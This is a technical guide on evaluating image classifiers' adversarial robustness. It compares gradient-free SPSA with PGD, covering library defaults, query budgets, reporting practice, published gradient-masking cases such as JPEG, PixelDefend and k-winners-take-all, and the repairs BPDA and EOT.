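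If no undefended copy exists, the evaluator can raise ε on the defended model, where accuracy should keep falling. At ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. SPSA needs at least 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 to move a pixel value that far.

Passing these checks rules out gross errors, but the search may still not be thorough enough for a robust model, which is much harder to attack.

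### Published settings and library defaults

The table gives the settings that Uesato and colleagues used in 2018 and the defaults of three libraries.

| Setting | Uesato and colleagues | CleverHans | Torchattacks | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 2/255 on ImageNet | none, user must set it | 0.3 in the code, 8/255 in the documentation | 4/255 |
| δ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
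| Adam learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Samples per step | 8,192 | 128 | 128 | 10 |
| Steps | at most 100 | none, user must set it | 1 | 20 |
| Early stopping | margin below −5 | off | not available | off |

The single step that Torchattacks takes by default covers only about a third of an 8/255 budget, and it moves many pixel values the wrong way. If the loss were linear and all the gradient's entries were equally large, this step would lower the margin only about 5% as much as the best permitted perturbation would. The default attack would therefore fail on almost every image that isn't already close to being misclassified.

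The default ε in Torchattacks is 0.3, or 76.5 levels, which a single step of 2.55 levels can't reach. But a user who raises the step count to 100 without setting ε gives SPSA almost ten times the usual budget, and SPSA may then seem to expose gradient masking in an ordinary model. Torchattacks also starts from the original image instead of a random point, and uses the same random directions for every image in a batch. An unlucky draw affects the whole batch, so the run is worth repeating with another seed.

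SPSA in ARES takes enough steps to cross the allowed region, but with only 10 samples per step, the direction of each gradient estimate is close to random. On CIFAR-10, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.06. Adam's running average would raise it to about 0.2 by the last step if the gradient stayed constant. If each sample takes two queries, the whole attack uses 400 queries, 1/4,096 of the published budget. The default ε in ARES is also half of RobustBench's, so comparing SPSA at that default with PGD at 8/255 would make SPSA look weaker than it is.

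CleverHans has no complete default attack because the user must choose ε and the number of steps. Its documentation also defines batch size differently from Algorithm 1 in the 2018 paper, so the published batch size of 8,192 could be read two ways. Under Algorithm 1, it means 16,384 queries per step. CleverHans counts the inputs evaluated for each update, so it would mean 4,096 directions and 8,192 queries per step. The maximum would then be 819,200 queries per image instead of 1,638,400, and the expected cosine on CIFAR-10 would be 0.76 instead of 0.85. The query totals below follow Algorithm 1 and would all halve under the CleverHans definition.

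The values of 0.01 for δ and the learning rate assume a 0–1 pixel scale. If the attack works on standardised inputs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same δ is only about half a level. On a 0–255 scale, it is a hundredth of a level, far too small to cross most rounding boundaries. The learning rate also becomes smaller relative to the pixel range, so the attack may run out of steps before it reaches the edge of the allowed region.

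The learning rate should also depend on ε. Uesato and colleagues list the same rate for both datasets, but at ε = 2/255 a single step of 2.55 pixel levels exceeds the budget of 2. Clipping keeps the image within the allowed region, but many pixel values will jump between its edges and the attack can't make fine adjustments. This setting still broke the JPEG defence completely, but a smaller rate is worth trying on a more robust model.

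### Tuning on a few images

Carlini and colleagues warn that SPSA has many settings that can be difficult to tune, and that the choice of settings for any attack can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. A practical approach is to compare settings by their average final margin on 20 images chosen at random from those that PGD did not break. Success rates are too coarse for this comparison because, with 20 images, they can change only in steps of five percentage points.

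1. Try δ at 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, with 2,048 directions and 100 steps.
2. Keep the best δ and double the number of directions to 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Stop when the improvement is no larger than the difference between two runs with different random seeds.
3. Double the number of steps at the chosen setting, and keep the longer run if it lowers the margin appreciably.

If the search goes up to 16,384 directions and the evaluator then doubles the steps at 8,192, this takes about 172 million queries, or nearly five hours at 10,000 forward passes per second. Repeated seeds and further learning rates add to that. If the number of directions has grown a lot, the evaluator should compare the values of δ again, since a small δ can do badly with few directions just because its estimates are noisier.

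Tuning δ on an undefended copy of the model would take less compute but could easily give the wrong value. In finite-difference attacks on MNIST, Bhagoji, He and colleagues found that with a logit-based loss, any δ from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave roughly the same success rate. Smaller values did worse because the differences between logits became too small to measure well. With cross-entropy, the choice of δ mattered more, and the best value was 1.0. The range that works may be much narrower for a model with masked gradients, since δ has to be large enough to step over whatever makes the gradient misleading.

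Tuning on test images is legitimate here because an adversarial image is valid however the attacker found it. Successes from the tuning runs can therefore count towards the combined robust accuracy. Any comparison of success rates between SPSA and PGD should exclude them, because the tuning images received more attempts than the others.

### Spending the budget on unbroken images

An image that PGD has broken counts as an error whatever SPSA does. If PGD leaves 470 of 1,000 images correctly classified, the full SPSA attack needs to run only on those:

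$$470 \times 1{,}638{,}400 \approx 7.7 \times 10^8 \text{ queries}$$

Attacking all 1,000 could take up to $1.6 \times 10^9$ forward passes. At 10,000 passes per second, the maximum time falls from 46 hours to 21.

The actual saving is smaller if SPSA stops early, because it then uses few queries on the images it breaks. On the adversarially trained network of Uesato and colleagues, 47% of images survived PGD, 51% survived SPSA, and 0.2% survived PGD but not SPSA. For 1,000 images, this gives roughly the following counts, counting images misclassified from the start as broken by both attacks.

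| | SPSA breaks the image | SPSA fails |
|---|---|---|
| PGD breaks the image | 488 | 42 |
| PGD fails | 2 | 468 |

If SPSA needs ten steps for each image it breaks, the 530 images in the first row would take about 149 million queries. Nearly half of those queries would go to the 42 images that SPSA never breaks. Skipping the row would reduce a realistic total of 916 million queries by 16%.

The evaluator then doesn't know how accurate the model is under SPSA alone. In this example, SPSA fails on 468 of the 470 images it attacks, but reporting 99.6% accuracy under SPSA would be misleading because PGD has already removed the easier images. The combined accuracy of 46.8% is correct.

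Running SPSA on a random sample of the images that PGD broke gives an estimate of accuracy under SPSA alone. It also tests SPSA on the defended model itself, using images known to have an adversarial perturbation. Suppose that SPSA breaks 45 of 50 such images. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 79% to 96%, so it would fail on between 23 and 113 of all 530. Adding the 468 images that survived both attacks gives an accuracy under SPSA alone of 49% to 58%. The sample takes at most 82 million queries, and far fewer if most of the images break quickly. A larger sample would narrow the range if the evaluator needs a more precise comparison.

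### Recording the final loss

The final margin on an image is much more informative than whether the attack succeeded. If PGD leaves an image with a margin of 2.0 and SPSA leaves it with 0.1, both count as failures, but SPSA found a better perturbation.

Uesato and colleagues plotted the two final margins against each other for every image. A point lies on the diagonal if both attacks did equally well, and to one side if SPSA did better. On their adversarially trained network, the attacks found similarly adversarial perturbations for almost all images. The images that both attacks failed to break are the most informative, because an attack with early stopping stops lowering the margin once it succeeds. Single runs from the same starting point make the fairest comparison, since the best of ten PGD runs tends to have a lower margin than one SPSA run even if the two methods are equally good.

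For each image, the evaluator should save each attack's lowest margin, the step at which it occurred, the number of queries and the random seed. Saving the perturbed image is also useful, because anyone with the model can check it in one forward pass. Margins are comparable only within one model, because they depend on the scale of its logits.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask for the settings of every attack and for an account of how the evaluator chose them. For SPSA beside PGD, a reader needs to know:

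- the norm, ε and pixel scale, and whether δ and the learning rate use that scale too
- how many images the evaluator tested, how they were selected, and the model's accuracy on them without an attack
- the loss, optimiser, starting point and stopping rule of each attack
- PGD's steps, step size and restarts, and the result of doubling the steps
- SPSA's δ, learning rate, steps and directions per step, with the maximum and average number of queries per image
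- which other settings the evaluator tried, and on which images
- SPSA's result on the undefended copy
- how many images both attacks broke, only PGD broke, only SPSA broke and neither broke, with the final margins
- the library and its version, the numerical precision, and where to find the code and the model's weights

The number of directions per step is easy to leave out of a report. The CleverHans manual by Papernot and colleagues lists SPSA's parameters as ε, the number of steps, the learning rate and δ. A report that gives only these four values could describe an attack with 10 directions per step or one with 8,192.

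They also ask users to state the library's version, and advise comparing results only between releases with the same major version number, which changes whenever a bug fix alters benchmark results. The scaling bug is a reason to name the optimiser as well, because Adam made the bug nearly harmless. The user who reported it in CleverHans' *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly* found it while writing a PyTorch version, which scaled the gradient correctly. With plain gradient steps, the two versions would give different results.

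For the overall result, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case for each image before averaging. Let $c(x')$ be 1 if the model classifies $x'$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $a(x_i)$ be the image that attack $a$ returns for the $i$-th of $m$ test images. Robust accuracy under a set of attacks $A$ is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \min_{a \in A}\ c(a(x_i))$$

Averaging first and then reporting the lowest figure for any single attack always gives the same result or a higher one. In the example above, it would give 47.0% instead of 46.8%. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of diverse, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates.

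"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (February 2019) includes a checklist that it describes as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. The checklist recommends at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only the predicted label, and suggests ZOO, SPSA, NES and Boundary Attack. AutoAttack, published in 2020, includes the gradient-free Square Attack but no label-only attack, so an evaluator who wants to satisfy the checklist has to add one, such as RayS for an ℓ∞ budget.

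## Cases where gradient-free attacks succeeded and PGD failed

In several published cases, a gradient-free attack found adversarial images for a model that had seemed robust to earlier attacks. Those earlier attacks varied widely in strength, and some were not PGD on the model itself. For each case, the table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly under the earlier attack and under the gradient-free attack.

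| Model | Earlier or gradient-based attack | Accuracy | Gradient-free attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before an ImageNet classifier, ε = 2/255 (2018) | PGD images made for the undefended classifier | 15 | SPSA | 0 |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (2018) | Single-step attack on the undefended classifier | 75 | SPSA | 10 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (2020) | The designers' own tests | 50.0 | Averaged finite differences | 0.16 |
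| Eight robust MNIST networks, ε = 0.3 (2020) | Best of five gradient attacks | 85.4–94.8 | Square Attack | 83.1–94.0 |
| Laplacian random features, KMNIST, ε = 8/255 (2026) | PGD, 100 steps | 84.62 | SPSA | 30.12 |

### JPEG compression and PixelDefend

In 2017, Guo and colleagues proposed defending an ordinary classifier by transforming each image before classifying it. One of their weaker transformations was JPEG compression, which divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as 64 frequency coefficients, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. As in other rounding defences, the rounding leaves PGD no gradient to follow.

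Guo and colleagues used transfer attacks instead. They made adversarial images for the classifier without the transformation and then tested them on the defended model. Uesato and colleagues repeated this test at ε = 2/255, using PGD to make high-confidence adversarial images and JPEG compression at quality 75 as the transformation. Accuracy was 0% without the compression and 15% with it. When they ran SPSA on the whole model, including the compression, accuracy fell to 0%.

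SPSA works despite the rounding because its two probes are far enough apart for many JPEG coefficients to round differently. With δ = 0.01, every colour value differs by 5.1 levels between the probes. At quality 75, JPEG's standard brightness table has rounding steps from 5 to 61. With random directions, a brightness coefficient therefore has a chance of about 4% to 50% of rounding differently at the two probes, depending on its step. An ImageNet image has about 50,000 of these coefficients, so thousands of them change between the probes, and the loss almost always changes too.

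PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses its optimisation loop to change each pixel value by up to 16 levels before classifying the image. If an attacker can change each value by at most 8 levels, the original image is always within PixelDefend's reach, so a perfect version of the defence could undo any attack. Song and colleagues tried a gradient attack on the complete model, but the model's gradients vanish. The strongest attack in their evaluation was a transferred single-step attack, and Uesato and colleagues confirmed that it left accuracy at 75%. SPSA on the complete model reduced accuracy to 10% on 100 images.

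Athalye and colleagues reduced the same defence's accuracy to 9% with BPDA, a gradient attack that replaces the optimisation loop with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. This is well within the sampling error of the SPSA result, which ranges from 5.5% to 17.4%. The two attacks have little in common, since SPSA doesn't use gradients and BPDA's bypass the loop. The two teams may also have attacked somewhat different versions of PixelDefend, because Uesato and colleagues had rewritten its optimisation to make it faster. The similarity of their results is good evidence that the defence left most images vulnerable.

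Neither case shows a gradient-free attack doing better than a well-run PGD attack. The earlier attacks were transfer attacks, and the one on PixelDefend took only one step. A transfer attack can fail even on a model with good gradients. Uesato and colleagues also tested a defence that cleans up each image with a neural network before classifying it. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet under a transfer attack, but PGD on the complete model, including the clean-up network, reduced this to 0%. The defence that randomly resizes and pads images kept 36% accuracy under a transfer attack and 1% under a gradient attack on the average loss.

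Much of SPSA's advantage on JPEG and PixelDefend may therefore have come from attacking the whole model. When Dong and colleagues adapted their gradient attack to JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, the attack came within about a point of SPSA.

A non-differentiable step is also not evidence of robustness by itself. Uesato and colleagues point out that a designer can make any classifier non-differentiable by having it output only its top class, but every adversarial image will still fool it.

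### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues designed a network in 2020 whose gradients would deliberately mislead an attacker. Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Their k-winners-take-all activation keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

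In the version with the strongest reported results, $k$ is a tenth of the layer's size, so a layer with 1,000 values keeps its 100 largest. A tiny change in the image can lift the 101st largest value above the 100th. The 100th then drops to zero, and the 101st jumps from zero to its full size. The layers that follow receive a different set of active values, which can cause further jumps. The gradient does not capture these jumps because it describes how the loss changes while the set of active values stays the same.

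In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first tried PGD with 400 steps instead of the 40 that Xiao and colleagues had used. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They then plotted the margin as they moved an image in a random direction by up to 0.1% of the pixel range, or about a quarter of one 8-bit pixel level. The margin stayed roughly constant over short plateaus and jumped between them. A PGD step of one level would cross several plateaus, so the slope at the starting point is a poor predictor of the margin after the step.

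Their successful attack estimated the gradient from 20,000 points around the current image, in pairs on opposite sides of it. The text describes finite differences, but the formula in the appendix has gradient symbols in front of both losses. Implementing the formula literally would average ordinary gradients measured on the plateaus, which miss the jumps between them. The estimator described in the text is the same as in NES, applied to cross-entropy with a standard deviation of 8/255, about three times the usual δ for SPSA. Running it for 100 steps takes 2 million forward passes per image, 22% more than SPSA at its published settings.

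The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all activation from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, and that of one without adversarial training from 13.1% to 0%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has ordinary activations, kept 44.04% under AutoAttack. Adding k-winners-take-all therefore seems to have destroyed the benefit of adversarial training, probably because adversarial training only helps if the attack used in training reliably finds adversarial images, and PGD doesn't do so here.

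Croce and Hein saw the same pattern on an adversarially trained network with this activation. The gradient attack FAB found no adversarial images, while Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 20.44% and found more with a larger budget.

PGD can fail partly because an implementation returns the last image instead of the best one it found. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, attacks a k-winners-take-all network on five CIFAR-10 images. A common implementation of PGD broke none of them in 100 steps, while a version that kept the best image from any step broke two. PGD with finite differences averaged over 300 samples per step broke four. With only five images, the last result is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 4% to 62%, so the tutorial illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. The gain from keeping the best image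 fits the observation by Tramèr and colleagues that PGD finds adversarial images by accident and then moves on.

### Neural ODEs

A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation, which a numerical solver follows from input to output. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) describes a provably stable version. With ordinary training, the network resisted PGD about as well as the best methods of the time and kept its accuracy on unperturbed images.

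The paper traces this apparent robustness mainly to the solver. Adaptive solvers estimate their own error and adjust the length of each step. Three of these solvers masked the gradients of the training loss, and DOPRI5 did so especially strongly. This may happen because a slight change in the image alters the solver's choice of steps, which adds small irregularities to the loss.

SPSA succeeded despite the masking, but so did an attack by Carlini and Wagner that follows the gradient of a different objective. The model therefore had usable gradients, and the loss used in PGD was at least part of the problem. SPSA showed that PGD had overestimated the model's robustness, but an evaluator could have shown this with much less computation by changing the loss.

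### Square Attack in AutoAttack's original table

Croce and Hein's main results table covers 46 models without random components, and Square Attack was the strongest single attack on nine of them. Eight are MNIST networks trained for robustness with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, and the ninth is the k-winners-take-all network. The table below compares each model's accuracy (%) under Square Attack with its lowest accuracy under any of five gradient attacks. Two of the five are not part of AutoAttack and were run separately with five random restarts.

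| Network | No attack | Best gradient attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 98.38 | 94.77 | 93.97 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 98.34 | 93.84 | 92.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019), TRADES | 99.48 | 93.58 | 92.97 |
| Ding and colleagues | 98.95 | 94.03 | 91.42 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 99.35 | 94.12 | 90.86 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.53 | 89.75 | 88.56 |
| Jang and colleagues | 98.47 | 92.15 | 88.00 |
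| Wong and colleagues | 98.50 | 85.39 | 83.07 |
| Xiao and colleagues, k-winners-take-all (CIFAR-10) | 79.28 | 31.27 | 20.44 |

On the eight MNIST networks, Square Attack's lead is between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. This is much smaller than in the other cases, but the gradient attacks were strong and Square Attack led on all eight. Adding AutoAttack's three gradient attacks to Square Attack lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points on each network. On a ninth MNIST network, Square Attack and the PGD variant with the rescaled margin loss both reduced accuracy to 0%.

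The dataset and budget seem to matter more than the training method. Six of the eight groups with MNIST networks in the table also have CIFAR-10 networks among the 46 models. The best gradient attack beat Square Attack on all of those CIFAR-10 networks, by almost 9 points on Mądry and colleagues' network.

MNIST images are mostly pure black and white, and the budget of 0.3 is about ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. A network trained against such large changes may learn to treat every pixel value below some threshold as black. Small changes below the threshold would then not affect the output, so the gradient there would be zero. Square Attack changes pixel values by the full budget and could reach the threshold in one step. This explanation is plausible, but the table can't confirm it.

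Square Attack beat PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 16 of the 46 models. On seven of those 16, however, PGD with the rescaled margin loss matched or beat Square Attack.

Square Attack wasn't the strongest attack on any of the randomised models that Croce and Hein tested it on. For example, three versions of a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues kept 73% to 79% accuracy under Square Attack at 8/255, but only 7% to 12% under PGD on cross-entropy.

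### Random features with a Laplacian kernel

The most detailed recent case comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine classifies an image by comparing it with the training images. Its score for each class is a weighted sum of similarities, and the kernel is the function that measures them. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both fall with the distance between two images $x$ and $z$, at a rate set by a length scale $s$:

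$$K_{\text{Gauss}}(x,z) = e^{-\lVert x-z\rVert^2/2s^2}, \qquad K_{\text{Lap}}(x,z) = e^{-\lVert x-z\rVert/s}$$

Comparing every new image with tens of thousands of training images is slow. A random-feature classifier approximates the kernel with $m$ random waves, so its cost no longer depends on the number of training images. In a common form, the score for one class is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i\cos(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

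Training sets the coefficients $\theta_i$, while the frequency vectors $w_i$ and phases $b_i$ are random and stay fixed. PGD failed on the random-feature version of the Laplacian kernel but not on the exact Laplacian kernel machines in the same study.

The researchers compared SPSA with PGD on three datasets of small greyscale images with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). Both attacks maximised cross-entropy. PGD took 100 steps of ε/10. SPSA averaged its gradient estimate over 16 random directions per step and used δ = ε/2, limited to between 0.0001 and 0.001. At every budget of 1/255 or more, δ was therefore 0.001, which is a tenth of its usual value and about a quarter of a grey level. The description of SPSA doesn't give the number of steps, so its total computation is unknown.

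The table shows results for two classifiers with 50,000 random features each, trained with cross-entropy. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| ε | Laplacian, KMNIST: PGD | Laplacian, KMNIST: SPSA | Gaussian, Fashion-MNIST: PGD | Gaussian, Fashion-MNIST: SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43 | 89.43 | 89.66 | 89.66 |
| 1/255 | 87.22 | 77.11 | 84.63 | 85.69 |
| 4/255 | 85.84 | 56.25 | 63.72 | 69.58 |
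| 8/255 | 84.62 | 30.12 | 42.91 | 49.19 |
| 20/255 | 81.08 | 8.55 | 6.85 | 15.96 |
| 40/255 | 71.15 | 8.07 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 55/255 | 59.37 | 8.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On the Gaussian classifier, SPSA is weaker than PGD at every budget, by up to 9 points. This is expected because SPSA's gradient estimate is crude. With 16 directions and 784 pixels, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only 0.14 on a linear loss. On the Laplacian classifier, however, SPSA leaves accuracy 54.5 points lower than PGD does at 8/255, and 72.5 points lower at 20/255.

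Anyone comparing models by their PGD results alone would have badly overestimated the Laplacian classifier's robustness. At 40/255 on KMNIST, PGD left this classifier with 71.15% accuracy even though it had no adversarial training, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. SPSA reduced the Laplacian classifier's accuracy to 8.07%.

Even the SPSA accuracy figures are probably too high. From 20/255 onwards, accuracy under SPSA hardly falls, although the attacker is allowed larger and larger perturbations. The last 8% may be images on which this version of SPSA fails, for example because the model is so confident that cross-entropy is the same at both points where SPSA measures it. Such saturation can't easily explain PGD's much larger failure, because SPSA used the same loss.

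The two classifiers in the table differ in dataset as well as kernel, so the table can't show that the kernel is responsible. Further experiments, with 10,000 to 60,000 features and five random seeds, largely confirm that it is. Masking occurred in Laplacian random-feature classifiers on all three datasets, with either cross-entropy or squared-error training, but not in the Gaussian versions. Adding features made the Laplacian classifiers trained with cross-entropy more robust under both attacks, while the robustness of those trained with squared error varied erratically.

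#### Why heavy-tailed frequencies could mislead PGD

The researchers attribute the masking to the distribution of the frequencies. The frequencies are normally distributed for a Gaussian kernel but follow a Cauchy distribution for a Laplacian kernel, and the Cauchy distribution's heavy tails occasionally produce very large values. They argue that PGD can recover from uninformative gradients over several steps with the Gaussian kernel but much less well with the Laplacian kernel, and that SPSA avoids the problem because of how it estimates the gradient. They expect other heavy-tailed distributions to have the same effect.

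The gradient of the score shows how this could happen:

$$\nabla f(x) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i\sin(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,w_i$$

A wave's coefficient limits its effect on the score, however high its frequency, but its effect on the gradient is also proportional to the length of $w_i$. If the coefficients are all of similar size, a single Cauchy wave out of 50,000 supplies on average more than half of the gradient's squared length, but only about 1/50,000 of the variation in the score. The gradient then contains almost no information about the other 49,999 waves. With normally distributed frequencies and 784 pixels, nearly all the vectors $w_i$ have the same length to within a few per cent, so no single wave dominates.

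PGD's steps are far too large to follow the fastest waves. The researchers tried length scales from 0.1 to 10. Even at 10, which gives the lowest frequencies, the longest of 50,000 frequency vectors typically has a length of about 160,000. If every pixel moves in the direction that matches this wave, the wave completes a cycle every 0.0004 levels. At ε = 8/255, each PGD step is 0.8 levels, or roughly 1,800 cycles. The gradient is correct at the start of the step but useless for predicting the wave's value at the end.

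SPSA smooths these waves away on average, even with its small δ. By the damping formula for SPSA, at δ = 0.001 a wave spread evenly over the pixels keeps 61% of its slope if its frequency vector has length 1,000, about 1% if the length is 3,000, and almost none if it is 160,000. Each estimate still contains noise from the fast waves, and averaging over 16 directions removes little of it. The calculation therefore explains why SPSA should do better than PGD, but not why the gap is 50 points or more.

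It also suggests why the exact Laplacian kernel machines did not have this problem. The slope of the exact kernel never exceeds $1/s$. A finite sum of random waves can match the kernel's values closely and still have far steeper slopes at small scales, so the masking may be a side effect of the approximation.

The experiments show that PGD greatly overestimates the robustness of these classifiers. The role of the heavy tails is an inference, and the researchers say they haven't fully characterised the masking. Removing the few hundred fastest waves from a trained classifier would be a direct test. If the explanation is right, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images should hardly change, and PGD should begin to find the adversarial images that SPSA finds.

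## Finding out why the gradient-free attack won

Athalye and colleagues argue that an attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one without, so a win for the gradient-free attack means that the gradient attack has failed. It may have failed because the model contains a non-differentiable step, makes random draws, runs a long computation in which the gradient vanishes, or has a loss surface too rough for PGD's steps. It may also have failed despite good gradients, because the evaluator chose a poor loss, used too few steps or restarts, or made a coding error.

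Before looking for a cause, the evaluator should confirm the win by checking that the saved image is within the budget and classifying it again. One wrong label from a randomised model may be luck. If the model mislabels an image on 5% of draws, an attack that stops at the first error will succeed after about 20 queries on average without changing the image. Against two randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which an attack passed only if the model mislabelled the image ten times out of ten. An image that the model mislabels on 90% of draws would pass this test only 35% of the time.

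SPSA can beat PGD on a few images even when a model doesn't mask its gradients, because both attacks are imperfect searches and each will succeed on some images where the other fails. SPSA beat PGD on 0.2% of images for the adversarially trained network of Uesato and colleagues, which is a reason to give PGD more restarts on those images before suspecting anything else.

### Comparing gradients with finite differences

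A gradient predicts how the loss will change, and a few forward passes can test the prediction. Let $x$ be the image at which PGD stalled, $M$ the margin loss, $g$ its backpropagated gradient at $x$, and $v$ the vector of signs of $g$, which is the direction of PGD's steps apart from a minus sign. The predicted slope along $v$ is $g \cdot v$. The measured slope over a distance $\delta$ is

$$s(\delta) = \frac{M(x+\delta v) - M(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}$$

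On an ordinary network, the measured slope is close to the predicted one for very small δ and moves away from it as δ grows. Measuring the slope at five values of δ between 0.00001 and 0.03 takes ten forward passes per image. The smallest values need 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding error could otherwise be larger than the difference being measured. If $g$ is exactly zero, the evaluator can instead measure the slope along the line towards SPSA's adversarial image.

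The way in which the two slopes disagree narrows down the cause:

- If they agree at tiny δ but not at the size of a PGD step, the gradient is correct and the surface is too rough for it to be useful.
- If they disagree at every δ, backpropagation is not computing the derivative of this loss. The usual reason is a coding error, such as differentiating one loss and measuring another.
- If the gradient is zero and the measured slope is also zero until δ reaches a certain size, the model probably rounds its input or makes some other jump.
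- If the measured slope changes when the evaluator repeats the measurement, the model is random.

The rippled loss from the earlier example, $L(x) = x + 0.02\sin(200x)$, shows the first pattern. Where its derivative is −3, the measured slope is −2.97 at δ = 0.001, −0.82 at δ = 0.01 and 1.19 at δ = 0.03. At such a point, an attack needs a δ larger than 0.01 to detect the loss's overall upward trend.

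### Testing the search, the budget and the loss

Starting PGD from the image that SPSA found helps to distinguish a bad gradient from a bad search. That image is already misclassified, so the evaluator checks whether PGD can lower the margin further. Starting from a correctly classified image just short of the decision boundary is more informative. To find one, the evaluator can search the line between PGD's final image and SPSA's image, where every point is within the ℓ∞ budget if both ends are. Halving the interval ten times gives a correctly classified image and a misclassified one less than a thousandth of the original distance apart. If PGD with small steps then finds a misclassified image, its gradients work near the adversarial image, and more steps or restarts may be enough. If the margin rises, the gradients are misleading even there.

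A defence can appear robust only because the attack ran for too few steps. Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted PGD attack with ε = 16/255. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced this to 0.6% using PGD with many more steps. On MNIST, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a related defence, clean logit pairing, to 6.1%. Mosbach and colleagues found that clean logit pairing made PGD's search harder without making the network robust.

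Enlarging ε shows whether an attack is failing, but not why. At ε = 0.5, an attack can turn every image the same grey, so a classifier can be at most 10% accurate on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble whose designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget, so a weak attack accounted for nearly 30 percentage points of that, and possibly more. After removing components that made the gradients brittle and targeting several classes in turn, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 5% at ε = 0.031.

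The table summarises the tests. Several causes may be present at once, so the evaluator should repeat the tests after each repair.

| Symptom | Test | Repair if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient is zero or the code returns an error | Remove the defence's components one at a time until a gradient appears | BPDA for the component responsible |
| Cross-entropy gradient is zero on confident predictions | Compute the gradient of the logit margin | Margin loss |
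| Loss changes between two passes on the same image | Repeat the forward pass ten times, then freeze the random draw | EOT |
| Gradient is extremely small or large | Record its size after each stage of the backward pass | BPDA or reparameterisation |
| Gradient is right at tiny δ and wrong at PGD's step size | Measure slopes at several δ | Gradient of a smoothed loss |
| Gradient is wrong at every δ | Check each component separately in 64-bit arithmetic | Correct the code |
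| Margin is still falling at the last step | Double the steps and vary the step size | Longer run |
| Runs from different starts end at very different margins | Start beside SPSA's image | More restarts, including from other attacks' images |
| PGD passes an adversarial image but returns a correct one | Classify the image at every step | Return the image with the lowest margin |
| Attack breaks the undefended model only | Check which components the gradient passes through | Attack the complete model |
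| Accuracy stays high or rises as ε grows | Raise ε to 0.5 and then 1 | Use the other tests to find the cause |

### BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation

BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) repairs a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose that a defence applies a transformation $g$ before a classifier $f$, and that $g(x)$ is close to $x$, as it is for rounding or JPEG compression. The attack runs the complete model forwards, but on the backward pass it treats $g$ as if it left the image unchanged:

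$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The resulting gradient is only approximate, so Athalye and colleagues often needed more steps than usual. The substitution belongs only on the backward pass. When they also made it on the forward pass, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend, probably because the images were then optimized against a different model and had to transfer to the real one.

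Other steps need a stand-in with a better match. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The backward pass can use a ramp in place of each jump:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

where $l$ is the number of levels. (The paper gives the encoding as the floor of this ramp, which would be zero almost everywhere. It should be the ceiling.) The defence's designers had written their own attack for the encoded input, and it left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA left 0%.

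EOT (expectation over transformation) deals with randomness by attacking the average loss. If $t$ is the random transformation, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which the attack estimates from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step to attack a network that randomly drops activations, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Each step then takes ten times as much computation, but 100 steps still take the equivalent of only about 3,000 forward passes. A full SPSA run takes as much computation as 546 such attacks.

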